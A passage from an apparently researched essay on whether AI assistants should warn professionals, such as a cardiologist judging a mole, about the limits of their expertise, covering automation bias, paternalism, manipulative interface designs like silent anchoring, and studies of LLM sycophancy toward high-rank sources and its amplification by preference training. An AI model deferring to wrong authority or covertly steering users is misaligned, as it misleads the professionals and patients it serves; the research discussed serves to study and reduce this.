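The ranking may not have suited everyone. Most clinicians left fewer alerts unresolved over the weeks, but those with the worst rates got worse again towards the end. Korom and colleagues think these clinicians may have been disengaged in general. They might instead have resented their low ranking, and the figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Kluger and DeNisi found that more than a third of feedback effects were negative, which is a reason to find out before copying the method.

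Experts may discount advice because it comes from a machine, as the professional forecasters in Logg and colleagues' 2019 study did. Later tests with doctors have had mixed results. In *Do as AI say*, radiologists and doctors from internal and emergency medicine judged eight chest X-rays, each with advice that supposedly came from an AI system or from a radiologist. The radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label. But *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, the researchers' own summary, reports that wrong advice misled both groups of doctors whatever its label. A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used the same materials and found no convincing sign that doctors rated AI advice lower, and they were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI.

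*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* comes closest to measuring a backlash. Doctors looked for signs of cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes, and could revise their decisions after seeing the AI's assessment. They disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases, and 9% of the changes they made were from a right answer to a wrong one, even though the AI was right. Experienced examiners made such changes more than others did, and stayed more confident whether the AI was right or wrong. The researchers suggest that the experts were averse to taking advice from an algorithm. That is plausible, but people who look at a difficult image twice sometimes abandon a right answer without any such aversion.

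Some professionals who appear to resist a machine's corrections may just be getting little out of the tool. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could consult a language model and 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access therefore gained little of the model's advantage, but we can't tell from the scores whether they rejected good answers or never asked the questions that would have produced them.

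Doctors' accounts suggest that they want reasons. In the interviews reported in *Nothing works without the doctor*, physicians often relied on their own assessment when they could no longer follow the system's reasoning. The review of doctors' attitudes found 18 studies in which most respondents (64% to 86%) thought that a physician who disagreed with an AI would rely on their own judgment or ask a senior colleague. A good competence warning would recommend asking a colleague, so some doctors may accept that suggestion more readily than the machine's answer.

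### Identity and reputation

*Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* cites several writers who argue that disagreement with an algorithm challenges physicians' epistemic authority, their standing as the people whose judgment counts. Their argument describes a possible effect and does not establish how often doctors feel threatened or whether they make worse decisions when they do.

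A clinician in Penda's survey complained that "the AI rates me red" when they prescribed injections for patients who could not keep tablets down. The alert was about the prescription, but the clinician took it as a grade. If people take a remark about an injection as a grade, they are unlikely to take a remark about their competence more charitably. Still, every clinician with the tool who answered the survey said it had improved their care, and three-quarters said the improvement was substantial. More than a third of those with the tool did not answer, and they may have liked it less.

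Researchers have better evidence about reputation. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, a US hospital system, to read one of three descriptions of a physician recommending a new drug to a patient with diabetes. The recommendation was the same in all three.

| What the physician did | Clinical skill (out of 7) | Competence (out of 7) |
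|---|---|---|
| Used no AI | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| Used AI to check the decision | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| Used AI as the main aid to the decision | 3.79 | 3.71 |

Clinicians thought less of a colleague who used AI only to check a decision, and much less of one who relied on it. The same clinicians rated AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments. The participants volunteered from a mailing list of about 4,000 people and answered in August and September 2024. Clinicians may judge AI use less harshly now, since most physicians in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey used AI.

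This penalty also depends on others seeing that a professional uses AI. The cardiologist's colleagues need not find out that her assistant questioned her about a mole, unless it writes the warning into the patient's record. In the Kenyan trial, patients could not see the tool's messages, and they were equally satisfied with officers who had the tool and those who did not. How the AI becomes involved may also matter. In a study by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), laypeople who watched a technician perform a scan rated her expertise higher when an AI checked the work automatically than when she asked it for help. They trusted a technician less after an error, even if the AI had corrected it. A clinic might therefore spare its doctors some embarrassment by applying the same checks to everyone.

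The research gives strong evidence that doctors neglect correct warnings and good evidence that their reputations are at stake. It does not yet establish that a correction from a machine makes doctors resentful and worsens their decisions.

### Doctors who follow bad advice

Doctors can also defer too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, and training does not reliably prevent it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

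Physicians who received the faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group given faulty advice, compared with 90.5% in the other group. NEJM Clinician notes that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The errors affected half the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the physicians given faulty advice lost about 28 points on each case with a planted error.

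That is a large effect, but the trial compared bad advice with good advice, and no group worked without AI. Some of the gap therefore comes from the good advice helping physicians rather than the bad advice harming them. A physician who ignored ChatGPT's errors but got the case wrong by their own reasoning would also have widened the gap.

Experience helps, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

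| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Three wrong suggestions in ten is a lot, and readers in a real clinic might have learned to distrust such a product. But when the AI was right, as the middle column shows, the novices looked almost as good as the experts. So a hospital that tracked its radiologists' accuracy with a reliable AI switched on would learn very little about which of them could do the work without it.

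AI advice may even keep doctors from learning. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians treat a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a medicine that in fact worked equally well for everyone. The physicians saw the result each time they gave the medicine, so they could have discovered the mistake, but they generally went on trusting the AI. In a second experiment the medicine did nothing for anyone, and the physicians failed to notice that either. They had the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought builds skill, but the AI's labels seem to have kept them from learning from it.

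Timing could partly explain why clinicians in Kenya passed over good advice while doctors elsewhere accepted bad advice. Both groups may have anchored on whichever answer came first. In Kenya, the alert came after the officer had written something down, whereas doctors in the X-ray and mammogram experiments saw the advice before committing to an answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also reports signs of over-reliance when an AI made suggestions while physicians were still questioning a patient.

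Effort could explain another part. An officer who accepted a red alert might have to examine the patient again, order a test and explain a change of plan. In the 2025 study, visits with the tool took a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 without it. Accepting a ready-made diagnosis in an experiment takes no extra work. If effort matters this much, an assistant would help more by drafting the dermatology referral for the cardiologist to approve than by adding another sentence about why she needs it.

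### What a competence warning could add

None of these trials tested warnings that a matter might lie outside a professional's validated skill, and apparently no other trial has. The third premise, that such warnings improve decisions, has therefore not been tested directly on professionals. The trials do show how professionals go wrong with the help they already get, and a competence warning would address some of those failures much better than others.

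A competence warning would do little to stop clinicians ignoring alerts if it arrived as one more pop-up, but it might do more outside the consultation. Penda's rankings could become something like a competence warning if they used reviewers' verdicts instead of unresolved alerts and treated each kind of case separately. An officer might then learn that reviewers had disagreed with most of her treatments for skin infections. She could read up on them, or pay more attention to the yellow bell when the next such patient came in. The obstacle is the small number of checked cases. Reviewers in the 2025 study read only about 53 visits per clinician, across every kind of complaint.

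For clinical officers, a warning during the visit has a further drawback. They practise nearly the whole of medicine, so an assistant could truthfully tell them many times a day that a specialist would know more, often when there is no specialist to ask. An officer can act on "check the infant's heart", but "this may be beyond your training" may only worry her. Competence warnings make most sense when the professional can consult a better judge, as the cardiologist presumably can consult a dermatologist.

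The experienced endoscopists overruled correct advice in their own specialty, so it would be false to tell them that they were working outside it. Figures on how often experienced examiners are wrong when they overrule the AI would be fairer and more useful. The endoscopists could check those figures against their own cases.

The doctors most like the cardiologist are those from internal and emergency medicine who judged chest X-rays. They had less expertise in the task than the radiologists, and wrong advice misled them more. A competence warning would probably have made them defer even more, to bad advice as well as good. If an assistant tells the cardiologist she is a poor judge of moles and then gives its own opinion, it encourages her to adopt that opinion, and the mammogram experiment suggests how completely she might do so. It would be safer for the assistant to pair the warning with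 advice to consult a dermatologist, and to keep its diagnosis out of the note until the dermatologist has formed a view.

A warning about a professional's skill is a kind of label, and the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments kept believing labels that the results contradicted. If a cardiologist who had been warned about judging moles took a course in dermatoscopy and began to judge them well, she and her assistant might both keep treating her as unable to. An assistant that gives competence warnings would need to look for evidence that they are out of date, and tell her when they are.

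## When a warning is paternalistic or manipulative

An accurate and useful warning can still be a bad way to treat someone. The argument's fourth premise is that a system can tell professionals about the limits of their skill without disrespect or manipulation. The most likely objection is that such a warning is paternalistic. People use that word loosely for any unwelcome advice, but philosophers use it more narrowly.

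### Who bears the error

Gerald Dworkin gives a standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person acts paternalistically towards another if three conditions hold:

1. The act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented to it.
3. The only reason for it is a belief that it will benefit that person, or promote their interests or values.

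A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own safety meets all three conditions. Telling the cardiologist that her specialty gives little feedback on moles does not meet the third, because the purpose is to protect her patient. It hardly meets the first either, since she can read the remark and sign the note anyway. Software that refused to file the note until she referred the patient would interfere with her, but for his sake, much as a speed limit restricts drivers to protect pedestrians.

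Dworkin asks whether "only" is too strict, because people often act for several reasons. The clinic may also want to spare its doctors regret and lawsuits. But the patient's safety alone would justify the warning, so the clinic does not have to appeal to the cardiologist's own good.

The patient might not want this protection. Dworkin describes a form of paternalism that restricts one group to protect another that has accepted the risk, as when a government bans cigarette manufacturing to protect people who choose to smoke. Suppose the patient knows that cardiologists learn little about moles and says he would still rather trust his cardiologist than see another doctor. Software that forced her to refer him would be paternalistic towards him. In the example, though, he hasn't accepted the risk. He thinks a doctor has checked his mole and doesn't know how little cardiologists learn about moles,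 and the warning gives her a chance to tell him.

The cardiologist might instead be judging a mole on her own arm. She decides at a glance that it is harmless and asks the assistant to cancel her appointment with a dermatologist. Her skill and the warning are the same as before, but the assistant would now be warning her for her own good. If she had told it not to give such warnings, it would also be acting without her consent.

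Even then, many opponents of paternalism would allow one warning. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can explain the danger to him, a soft paternalist would hold him back only to find out whether he knows about it, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. By that standard, the assistant could mention once that cardiologists rarely learn to judge moles, and then cancel the appointment. Arguing further or delaying the cancellation could be justified only by the hard paternalist's view that others may sometimes overrule an informed choice.

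The cardiologist can turn off warnings about the mole on her own arm, because the benefit she gives up is hers, but she cannot give up that benefit for her patient. A developer who offered a setting for turning off competence warnings could let users apply it to their private questions and let the clinic decide whether to apply it to questions about patients.

Silence can be the more paternalistic choice. One of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of paternalism is a teacher who is less than honest with a student about how little philosophical ability the student has. An assistant that recognised the cardiologist's limits but kept quiet to protect her feelings would be treating her the same way, withholding something she might well want to know, for her own good and without asking her.

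### Insult and authority

A warning that protects the patient can still demean the doctor. Suppose a cardiologist is assessing a mole. If the assistant tells her "You are not competent to judge this," it is judging her personally with no evidence beyond her job title. It would be more polite to say "Cardiologists rarely find out whether they were right about a mole," and the assistant can support that claim, which she can check against her own experience. Even this wording may embarrass the doctor if the patient can see the screen.

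The assistant should also apply its standard to itself. It has no record of judging this clinic's moles either, and a general-purpose model working from a phone photograph may be worse at it than she is. If it questions the basis for her opinion and then gives its own without the same caveat, it implies that its judgment is better than hers, which it has not shown.

The assistant would also wrong the doctor if it took over her decisions, for example by sending the referral without asking her or telling the patient that it doubted her. Writing the warning into the patient's record could do the same thing less obviously. Lawyers can obtain medical records in a malpractice case, and a note that she had overridden a warning about her competence would look very bad, even if she had been right to override it. She might start referring every mole to protect herself.

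Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of a nudge, define it as a change in how choices are presented that forbids no option and does not significantly change anyone's economic incentives. Sunstein counts warnings as nudges, and a competence warning on the screen fits the definition. The same warning in a permanent record does not, because professionals then have much to lose by disagreeing with it. But if nobody keeps the warnings, a clinic cannot learn which of them were right. It could store them where only the people who review its mistakes would see them.

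### Interfering with how someone thinks

Some philosophers extend the idea of paternalism from what people do to what they believe. Alvin Goldman, who introduced the term "epistemic paternalism" in 1991, wrote about people who control the evidence that others see. Judges, for example, keep some evidence from jurors because they expect jurors to give it too much weight. In 2013 Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij offered a broader account. He counts a practice as epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with someone's freedom to inquire as they see fit, without consulting them, in order to improve what they believe.

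A competence warning adds evidence, so it does not fit Goldman's pattern, in which evidence is withheld. Ahlstrom-Vij's account might cover the warning if it interrupts the cardiologist's thinking with a question she had not chosen to ask. But a colleague who asked her "Are you sure?" would do the same, and few people would call that wrong. She remains as free to inquire as before and is slightly better informed.

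The charge of paternalism or manipulation fits some of the silent designs better. In one version of the income experiment by Ma and colleagues, the software hid the AI's answer from people whenever it rated them above the AI, withholding evidence to make them more accurate. An assistant that withholds its reading of the photograph until the cardiologist has given hers does something similar, but only for a minute and for a good reason, which is to keep its reading from influencing hers.

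Consulting her first would remove most of the objection. If the clinic explains the rule when she starts using the assistant and she accepts it, she has chosen to work that way, much as surgeons do when they accept checklists.

Goldman himself thought that the case for controlling evidence depends on who has the control, how far it extends and what rights others have. These qualifications matter more for software than for a courtroom. A judge rules on the evidence in one trial, and a lawyer who disagrees can object and later appeal. When a company decides when its assistant will hold back an opinion, the decision applies to every doctor who uses the assistant, and the doctors may never find out that opinions are being held back.

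### Four designs and two tests for manipulation

Paternalism depends on motive and consent, whereas manipulation depends on the means, so manipulating the cardiologist for the patient's benefit would still be manipulation.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) argue that the influence has to be hidden. On their account, a manipulator steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, without the person noticing. Anthropic's definition emphasises illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. The two accounts agree about most cases, but they can differ when the influence is in plain sight.

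| Design | What the cardiologist sees | What she does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Open reason | "Cardiology gives little feedback on moles. A dermatologist could look at this one." | Nothing important |
| Selective timing | The same words, but only when she disagrees with the assistant | The rule that decides when the words appear |
| Unsupported figure | "Estimated chance that you are right: 62%." | Nobody has any record of her judgments of moles |
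| Silent anchoring | "Possible melanoma", before she has given an opinion | The software rated her below itself and chose the order for that reason |

Stating the reason openly is not manipulative on either account. The professional can check the reason, ignore it or answer it, perhaps by saying that she trained in dermatology first.

Selective timing is harder to judge because every warning is true. Suppose a clinician with little training in diagnosing moles judges 100 of them in a year, and her AI assistant disagrees with her about 20. If her limited training is worth mentioning, it is also relevant to the 80 moles they agree about, where both may have missed a melanoma. An assistant that mentions it only in the 20 disputes is using it to win arguments, and she may learn to expect a reminder of her limits whenever she doubts the software.

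A developer could reply that a warning does the most good when the assistant and the professional disagree, because disagreement is the best sign that someone is wrong. This is a fair reason to mention the disagreement, but the assistant can do that directly with a case warning, saying that it reads the mole differently because the border is uneven. Some selective timing is harmless. A clinic could show a clinician the remark about her skill before she reassures the patient, while she can still use it, and would lose nothing by telling her why it appears then.

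The unsupported figure gives her bad information more than it bypasses her reasoning. She may reason well from 62% to a referral, but the figure is deceptive because nobody had grounds for it. It is also manipulative if the developer knew the number was weak and chose it over words because numbers look like measurements.

Ma and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their estimates of people's ability were far from perfect, and warned that physicians could become falsely confident if a system overrated them. This was one of their reasons for trying designs that used the estimates without displaying them. But those designs rely on the same estimates, and people who see only a change in the order of the screens have no figure to doubt. When the figures were displayed, nearly a quarter of the people who saw them doubted them.

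Silent anchoring was one of those designs. Ma and colleagues, who invented it, wrote that they wanted to "leverage" cognitive biases. A year later, in their paper on self-confidence, they criticised the design for nudging users through the interface, which they said might compromise users' autonomy and raise ethical concerns. To avoid this, they proposed training in self-confidence, since people who know how good they are can decide for themselves when to follow an AI.

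Someone could defend the design with Thaler and Sunstein's best-known argument, which is that a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so it may as well be the healthy food. A screen also has to show something first. But the cafeteria arranges the food in the same way for everyone. The clinic could do the same by always asking for the doctor's opinion before showing the assistant's, which wouldn't require secretly judging anyone.

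Users' own reports would not settle whether the design respects them, because people would still feel free if the influence on them were well hidden. Participants in the 2023 study rated their autonomy in an exit survey, and most of the survey's ratings did not reliably differ between the designs. The survey also asked whether they accepted the software's estimate of their ability, so by the end they knew the estimate existed, but a doctor in a clinic might not know about it.

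If the clinic tells the cardiologist that the software shows its answer first when it rates her lower, the influence is no longer hidden, so it is manipulative on only one of the two accounts, if at all. Psychologists have found that warning people about anchoring does not reliably cure it, so the first answer may still sway her regardless of its merits. Asking for her opinion first avoids both problems. It might not reduce accuracy much either, since the silent designs helped mainly when the AI was wrong. One participant who had to answer first wrote, "I had made careful thinking before the AI's suggestion".

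### Whether to speak at all

Even an open and respectful warning interrupts someone's work, and the cardiologist might object that the state has already settled the question by licensing her. In the United States, a medical licence generally covers all of medicine, so she is legally entitled to judge a mole. But the licence shows only that she met the requirements for practising, not how often she is right about skin. The assistant can accept that she is entitled to judge the mole and still doubt that she judges it well.

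She has a stronger objection if she knows something that the assistant does not. Perhaps a dermatologist examined the same mole last month and she did not record it. The assistant can allow for this by asking, "Has a dermatologist seen this mole?" If so, she can just say yes, without having to defend herself against a mistaken assumption.

The clinician signs the note and will answer for it to the patient, the licensing board and possibly a court, while the assistant risks nothing. Her accountability is a good reason to leave the decision with her, but not for the assistant to stay silent, because people who will be blamed for a decision have more reason to want the relevant facts before they make it.

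Honesty is a limited reason for an AI assistant to speak up. When a clinician asks it to write "benign mole, no follow-up", the assistant is recording her opinion in her note, and leaving out its own doubts is not a lie. But if she asks whether the note looks all right, a plain yes would mislead her.

Risk to the patient gives the assistant a better reason to speak. The patient cannot see the risk, and there may be nobody else in the room who can point it out. However, nearly everything a doctor does affects a patient, so the same reason could support a remark about every prescription. Whether it justifies a particular warning depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, and on the drawbacks of giving the warning.

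Suppose, as before, that one mole in a hundred is a melanoma, and that the cardiologist would do as well as a primary-care physician. By the figures in Chen's review, she would recognise about four of the ten melanomas among 1,000 moles, and an experienced dermatologist would recognise about eight. If every warning led to a referral, it would take roughly 250 referrals to find one extra melanoma. Those 250 appointments and 250 worried patients matter much more than her irritation. So the assistant should be selective about which moles it warns her about, or suggest sending a photograph to a dermatologist, which takes less of everyone's time.

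### Other people who draw the line

Even if the cardiologist resents software that questions her competence, she might accept a limit set by an institution that is accountable for its decisions. Scope-of-practice laws already define what nurses, pharmacists and other professionals may do, and hospitals grant each doctor privileges, a list of the procedures the doctor may perform there. An assistant that reminded a doctor of the hospital's list would be applying a decision she could appeal, rather than one of its own.

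However, these rules mostly govern what people do, and a competence warning is about what they think. A hospital may refuse to let a cardiologist remove a mole, but it probably has no rule against her calling one harmless, even though that could do more damage.

Expert witnesses are in court to give opinions, and US federal courts require them to be qualified by their knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, argues that this role obliges witnesses to stay within their competence. He thinks that judges, lawyers and jurors can often tell from a witness's credentials and track record when the witness is going beyond it. In his view, judges should then exclude the witness, opposing lawyers should expose the problem in cross-examination, and jurors should give the testimony less weight.

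An assistant can also judge a professional by her credentials and, occasionally, her track record. But a witness can answer the challenge in public, before a judge who hears both sides, while the cardiologist gets a message on a screen. The comparison supports letting her reply, for example by telling the assistant about a course in dermatoscopy, and making sure her reply changes what the assistant does next.

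Satta also argues that a witness cannot avoid trespassing just by adding that he is not speaking as an expert. If that is right, the cardiologist may also trespass by telling the patient, "I'm not a dermatologist, but it looks fine to me." Jurors may remember the opinion and forget the disclaimer, and a patient who wants reassurance is at least as likely to do the same. The cardiologist would do better to make her reassurance conditional on a dermatologist's view, as Ballantyne's account allows.

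The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must also help those people understand its limits and stay alert to automation bias. As passed in 2024, the Act set these requirements to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

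The Act requires competence to oversee the machine. A cardiologist who cannot recognise melanoma would struggle to notice when software misreads one, so a clinic that used a high-risk system to read moles would have reason to put someone else in charge of it. That duty falls on the clinic, and the Act does not require the software to assess its user. An assistant that only drafts notes may not count as high-risk.

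### What developers have asked of their models

In the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues tell Claude not to flatter people, and to be suspicious if it is influencing someone in a way it would rather not admit to. That would rule out silent anchoring, and probably also a remark that appears only when the cardiologist disagrees. For legal activities that endanger only the user, they want Claude to lean towards respecting the user's choice, which fits her decision about the mole on her own arm.

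The constitution includes knowing the limits of one's expertise among the standards of professional work it sets for Claude. It discusses a user's claim to be a doctor mainly as a possible reason to share information that Claude would withhold from others. It does not directly discuss telling a doctor that a question lies outside her field.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) aimed to give users as much autonomy as was safe and feasible. It told the assistant not to flatter users or steer them towards its own agenda through means such as selective emphasis. If a conversation seemed to be moving away from a user's long-term goals, the assistant was to say so briefly and then accept the user's decision, much as a soft paternalist would.

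OpenAI has revised the Spec twice since August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the August changes, which include clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises. A cardiologist's claim that a mole is benign could be such a premise, and an assistant that questioned it would usually be giving a case warning. A new section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", presumably concerns the assistant's limits, not the user's.

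In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation of the spec around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency now means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care, another of the values, includes attention to the circumstances of those affected and respect for professional norms. A competence warning fits these values more easily than it fits the older aim of maximising autonomy, because it helps the cardiologist understand her position and takes account of the patient.

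The change in wording may have little practical effect. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the older rules on flattery and steering have probably survived in some form. OpenAI's summary of the October changes, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mentions memory, personalisation and human agency, but no rule about a user's competence.

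Mowshowitz mainly objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The cardiologist's request would make a better example. She has given a clear instruction about her own note. She is probably right about the subject but has little basis for being sure, and the person a mistake would harm is not part of the conversation.

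## Training a model to give such warnings

The argument's last premise is that developers can train a model to give competence warnings without worse side effects. Warning the cardiologist means questioning a doctor's judgment, and several experiments from 2026 suggest that models question people less readily the higher their rank.

### Deference to rank

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three small open-weight models multiple-choice questions of the kind used to license US doctors. Below each question they added a hint that a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician "thinks the answer is B", where B was wrong. The three models' accuracy fell to 15%, 29% and 34% when the hint came from the physician, but barely changed when it came from the first-year student.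 The size of the fall is unclear, because Joswin and colleagues report a starting accuracy of about 60% but also write that they scored only questions the models had got right without a hint, which would make the starting accuracy 100%.

Asking the models to reason in writing did not reliably help. In one case, a model correctly worked out that a patient's bicarbonate would be low, then chose the physician's option, in which it was high.

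In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) ran a similar test on 11 models with questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Each field had four ranks of endorser, for example from high-school student to professor. Endorsements of wrong answers generally did more harm as the endorser's rank rose, and the models often became more confident in their wrong answers. Endorsements of right answers also helped more as rank rose. One version of the DeepSeek-R1 model got 54% of the medical licensing questions right by itself, 92% when a physician endorsed the right answer and 19% when a physician endorsed a wrong one.

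Suppose a physician answers 70% of such questions correctly and her mistakes are spread evenly among them. By these figures, the model would also be right about 70% of the time if given her answers. That is much better than the 54% it gets alone, but the model would be nearly useless as a second opinion because it would mostly repeat her answers.

These experiments compared people of different ranks within the right field. They did not include experts from other fields, such as a cardiologist giving an opinion about skin. The results therefore show that models respond to rank, but not whether they detect when someone's expertise does not fit the question.

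Some deference may come from a model's own uncertainty. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, put each question to seven models 50 or 100 times, and counted a model as certain if it gave the same answer every time. In a separate conversation, they let the model answer and then suggested a new, wrong option. The table gives the average share of cases in which the models switched to it.

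| Questions | Switched when certain | Switched when uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the experiment, switched its answer in 16.6% of the diagnostic cases where it was certain and 18.1% of those where it was not. A model can give the same wrong answer a hundred times, so certainty in this sense does not mean it was right. Models were generally more likely to switch when the suggestion came from an attending physician or a panel of senior economists.

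A model that is unsure has some reason to listen to an expert, so Guo and colleagues suggest that an assistant for physicians should be more open to correction than one for patients. But a user's profession is too crude a guide. The cardiologist's assistant should be more open to correction about heart rhythms than about moles.

### Whether the user's own rank matters

An earlier study found that users' claims of expertise made almost no difference to how often models agreed with them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven small models on exam questions from 57 subjects. When the user stated a wrong opinion, the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. The user's claimed level of expertise (beginner, intermediate or expert) changed each model's rate by at most 4.4 percentage points.

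This conflicts less than it seems to with the finding by Ping and colleagues, described in the first section, that models gave in to physicians more often than to laypeople. The gap was only 3.9 percentage points, which Wang and colleagues would also have called negligible. It looks large as a ratio because those models seldom gave in to anyone.

The much larger effects in the 2026 experiments came from people outside the conversation. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested this difference directly by attributing the same wrong answer either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert. In seven of eight models, the verified source overturned 45% to 88% of the answers the model had got right. The user's claim had a smaller effect in most models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both.

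Kumar and Chopra then searched some of the open-weight models for the activity patterns that went with each kind of deference. In three model families, subtracting the source pattern cut agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points, while subtracting the user pattern cut it by at most 11. The two kinds of deference therefore seem at least partly separate, so a model could lose one and keep the other.

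That explains only some of the disagreement. Kumar and Chopra did not compare expert users with novices, and a "verified source" is not a physician. Wang and colleagues also found that models agreed with an opinion 13.6 points less on average when it was in the third person ("they believe") than in the first, so moving the expert outside the conversation does not by itself produce more deference. The order of the prompt may also matter, since Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question and Joswin and colleagues put it after. The most likely reading is that a user's claimed rank has a small effect, and that an outside authority can have a very large one, depending on the wording.

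The cardiologist could influence the assistant both as a user and as a source. She gives her opinion as a user when she tells it that the mole is benign. Once she signs the note, "benign mole" is part of the medical record, and the assistant may treat it as a source when another doctor opens the file next year. A model trained only to resist its users' opinions could still pass her mistake on to that doctor.

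### How training comes to reward agreement

Developers commonly train assistants on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of replies, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model to predict which reply raters will prefer. They then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how a bias among raters can pass through both stages. If raters favour replies that accept what the user said, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and training the assistant on those scores can amplify the bias.

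A small bias can grow a great deal. Suppose a user has said something false, and raters choose a reply that agrees over one that corrects the user 60% of the time. In the standard mathematical model of this training, the odds that the assistant will agree are multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the developer holds the assistant to its earlier behaviour. If the assistant agreed 10% of the time before training, it will agree about 46% of the time afterwards with $\beta = 0.2$, and about 86% with $\beta = 0.1$.

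Reward models do have this bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on four sets of questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question where the reward model had preferred the right one, the model switched to the wrong answer in 11.7% to 86.9% of cases. An attempt to remove the bias lowered the rate in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, but raised it from 75.6% to 88.7% in one of the others.

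Raters who judge outside their own field probably make this worse, because they cannot easily tell when the user is wrong. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reported in December 2024 that contractors rating answers from Google's Gemini model could no longer skip questions that needed expertise they lacked. They were told instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they did not know the field. Google replied that its raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, so the report does not establish that Gemini learned anything false from them. But a cardiologist comparing two replies to a doctor's question about a mole could tell which was clearer and more courteous, and might well prefer the one that agreed with the doctor.

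But preference training is not the only cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of five open-weight model families at successive stages of training. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, already gave more weight to a professor who specialised in the topic than to a stranger who was usually wrong. But they mostly kept their answers when a user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with further training gave in more often than its base model. Even on the questions where they had been firmest, the released models abandoned 6% to 52% of their right answers.

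In the Tülu 3 family, this was worst after the model was trained to imitate sample conversations, and preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew at every stage. Developers who want a model to question doctors therefore have to check their sample conversations as well as their raters. The results from the base models are more encouraging. If a model already distinguishes a specialist from an unreliable stranger, training only has to make the credibility it assigns depend on whether the person's expertise fits the question.

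### A proposed recipe

One shortcut would be to subtract the pattern of activity associated with deference. When Kumar and Chopra did this, one model's agreement with wrong sources on trivia questions fell from 42.7% to 5.2%, but another's barely changed. They did not test whether the models could still learn from correct sources. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites a finding that subtracting a similar pattern for sycophancy also suppresses agreement with users who are right. An assistant altered this way might reject a dermatologist's correct judgment about a mole.

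Training a model on examples could make its warnings more selective. Apparently nobody has yet trained a model to give competence warnings, so the method below is a proposal, though researchers have tried parts of it for other purposes.

1. Collect cases with known answers, such as photographs of moles with biopsy results and heart tracings with confirmed diagnoses. Most should be ordinary cases that the user handles well. Some should come from law, engineering and accounting, so that the model does not just learn a rule about doctors and moles.
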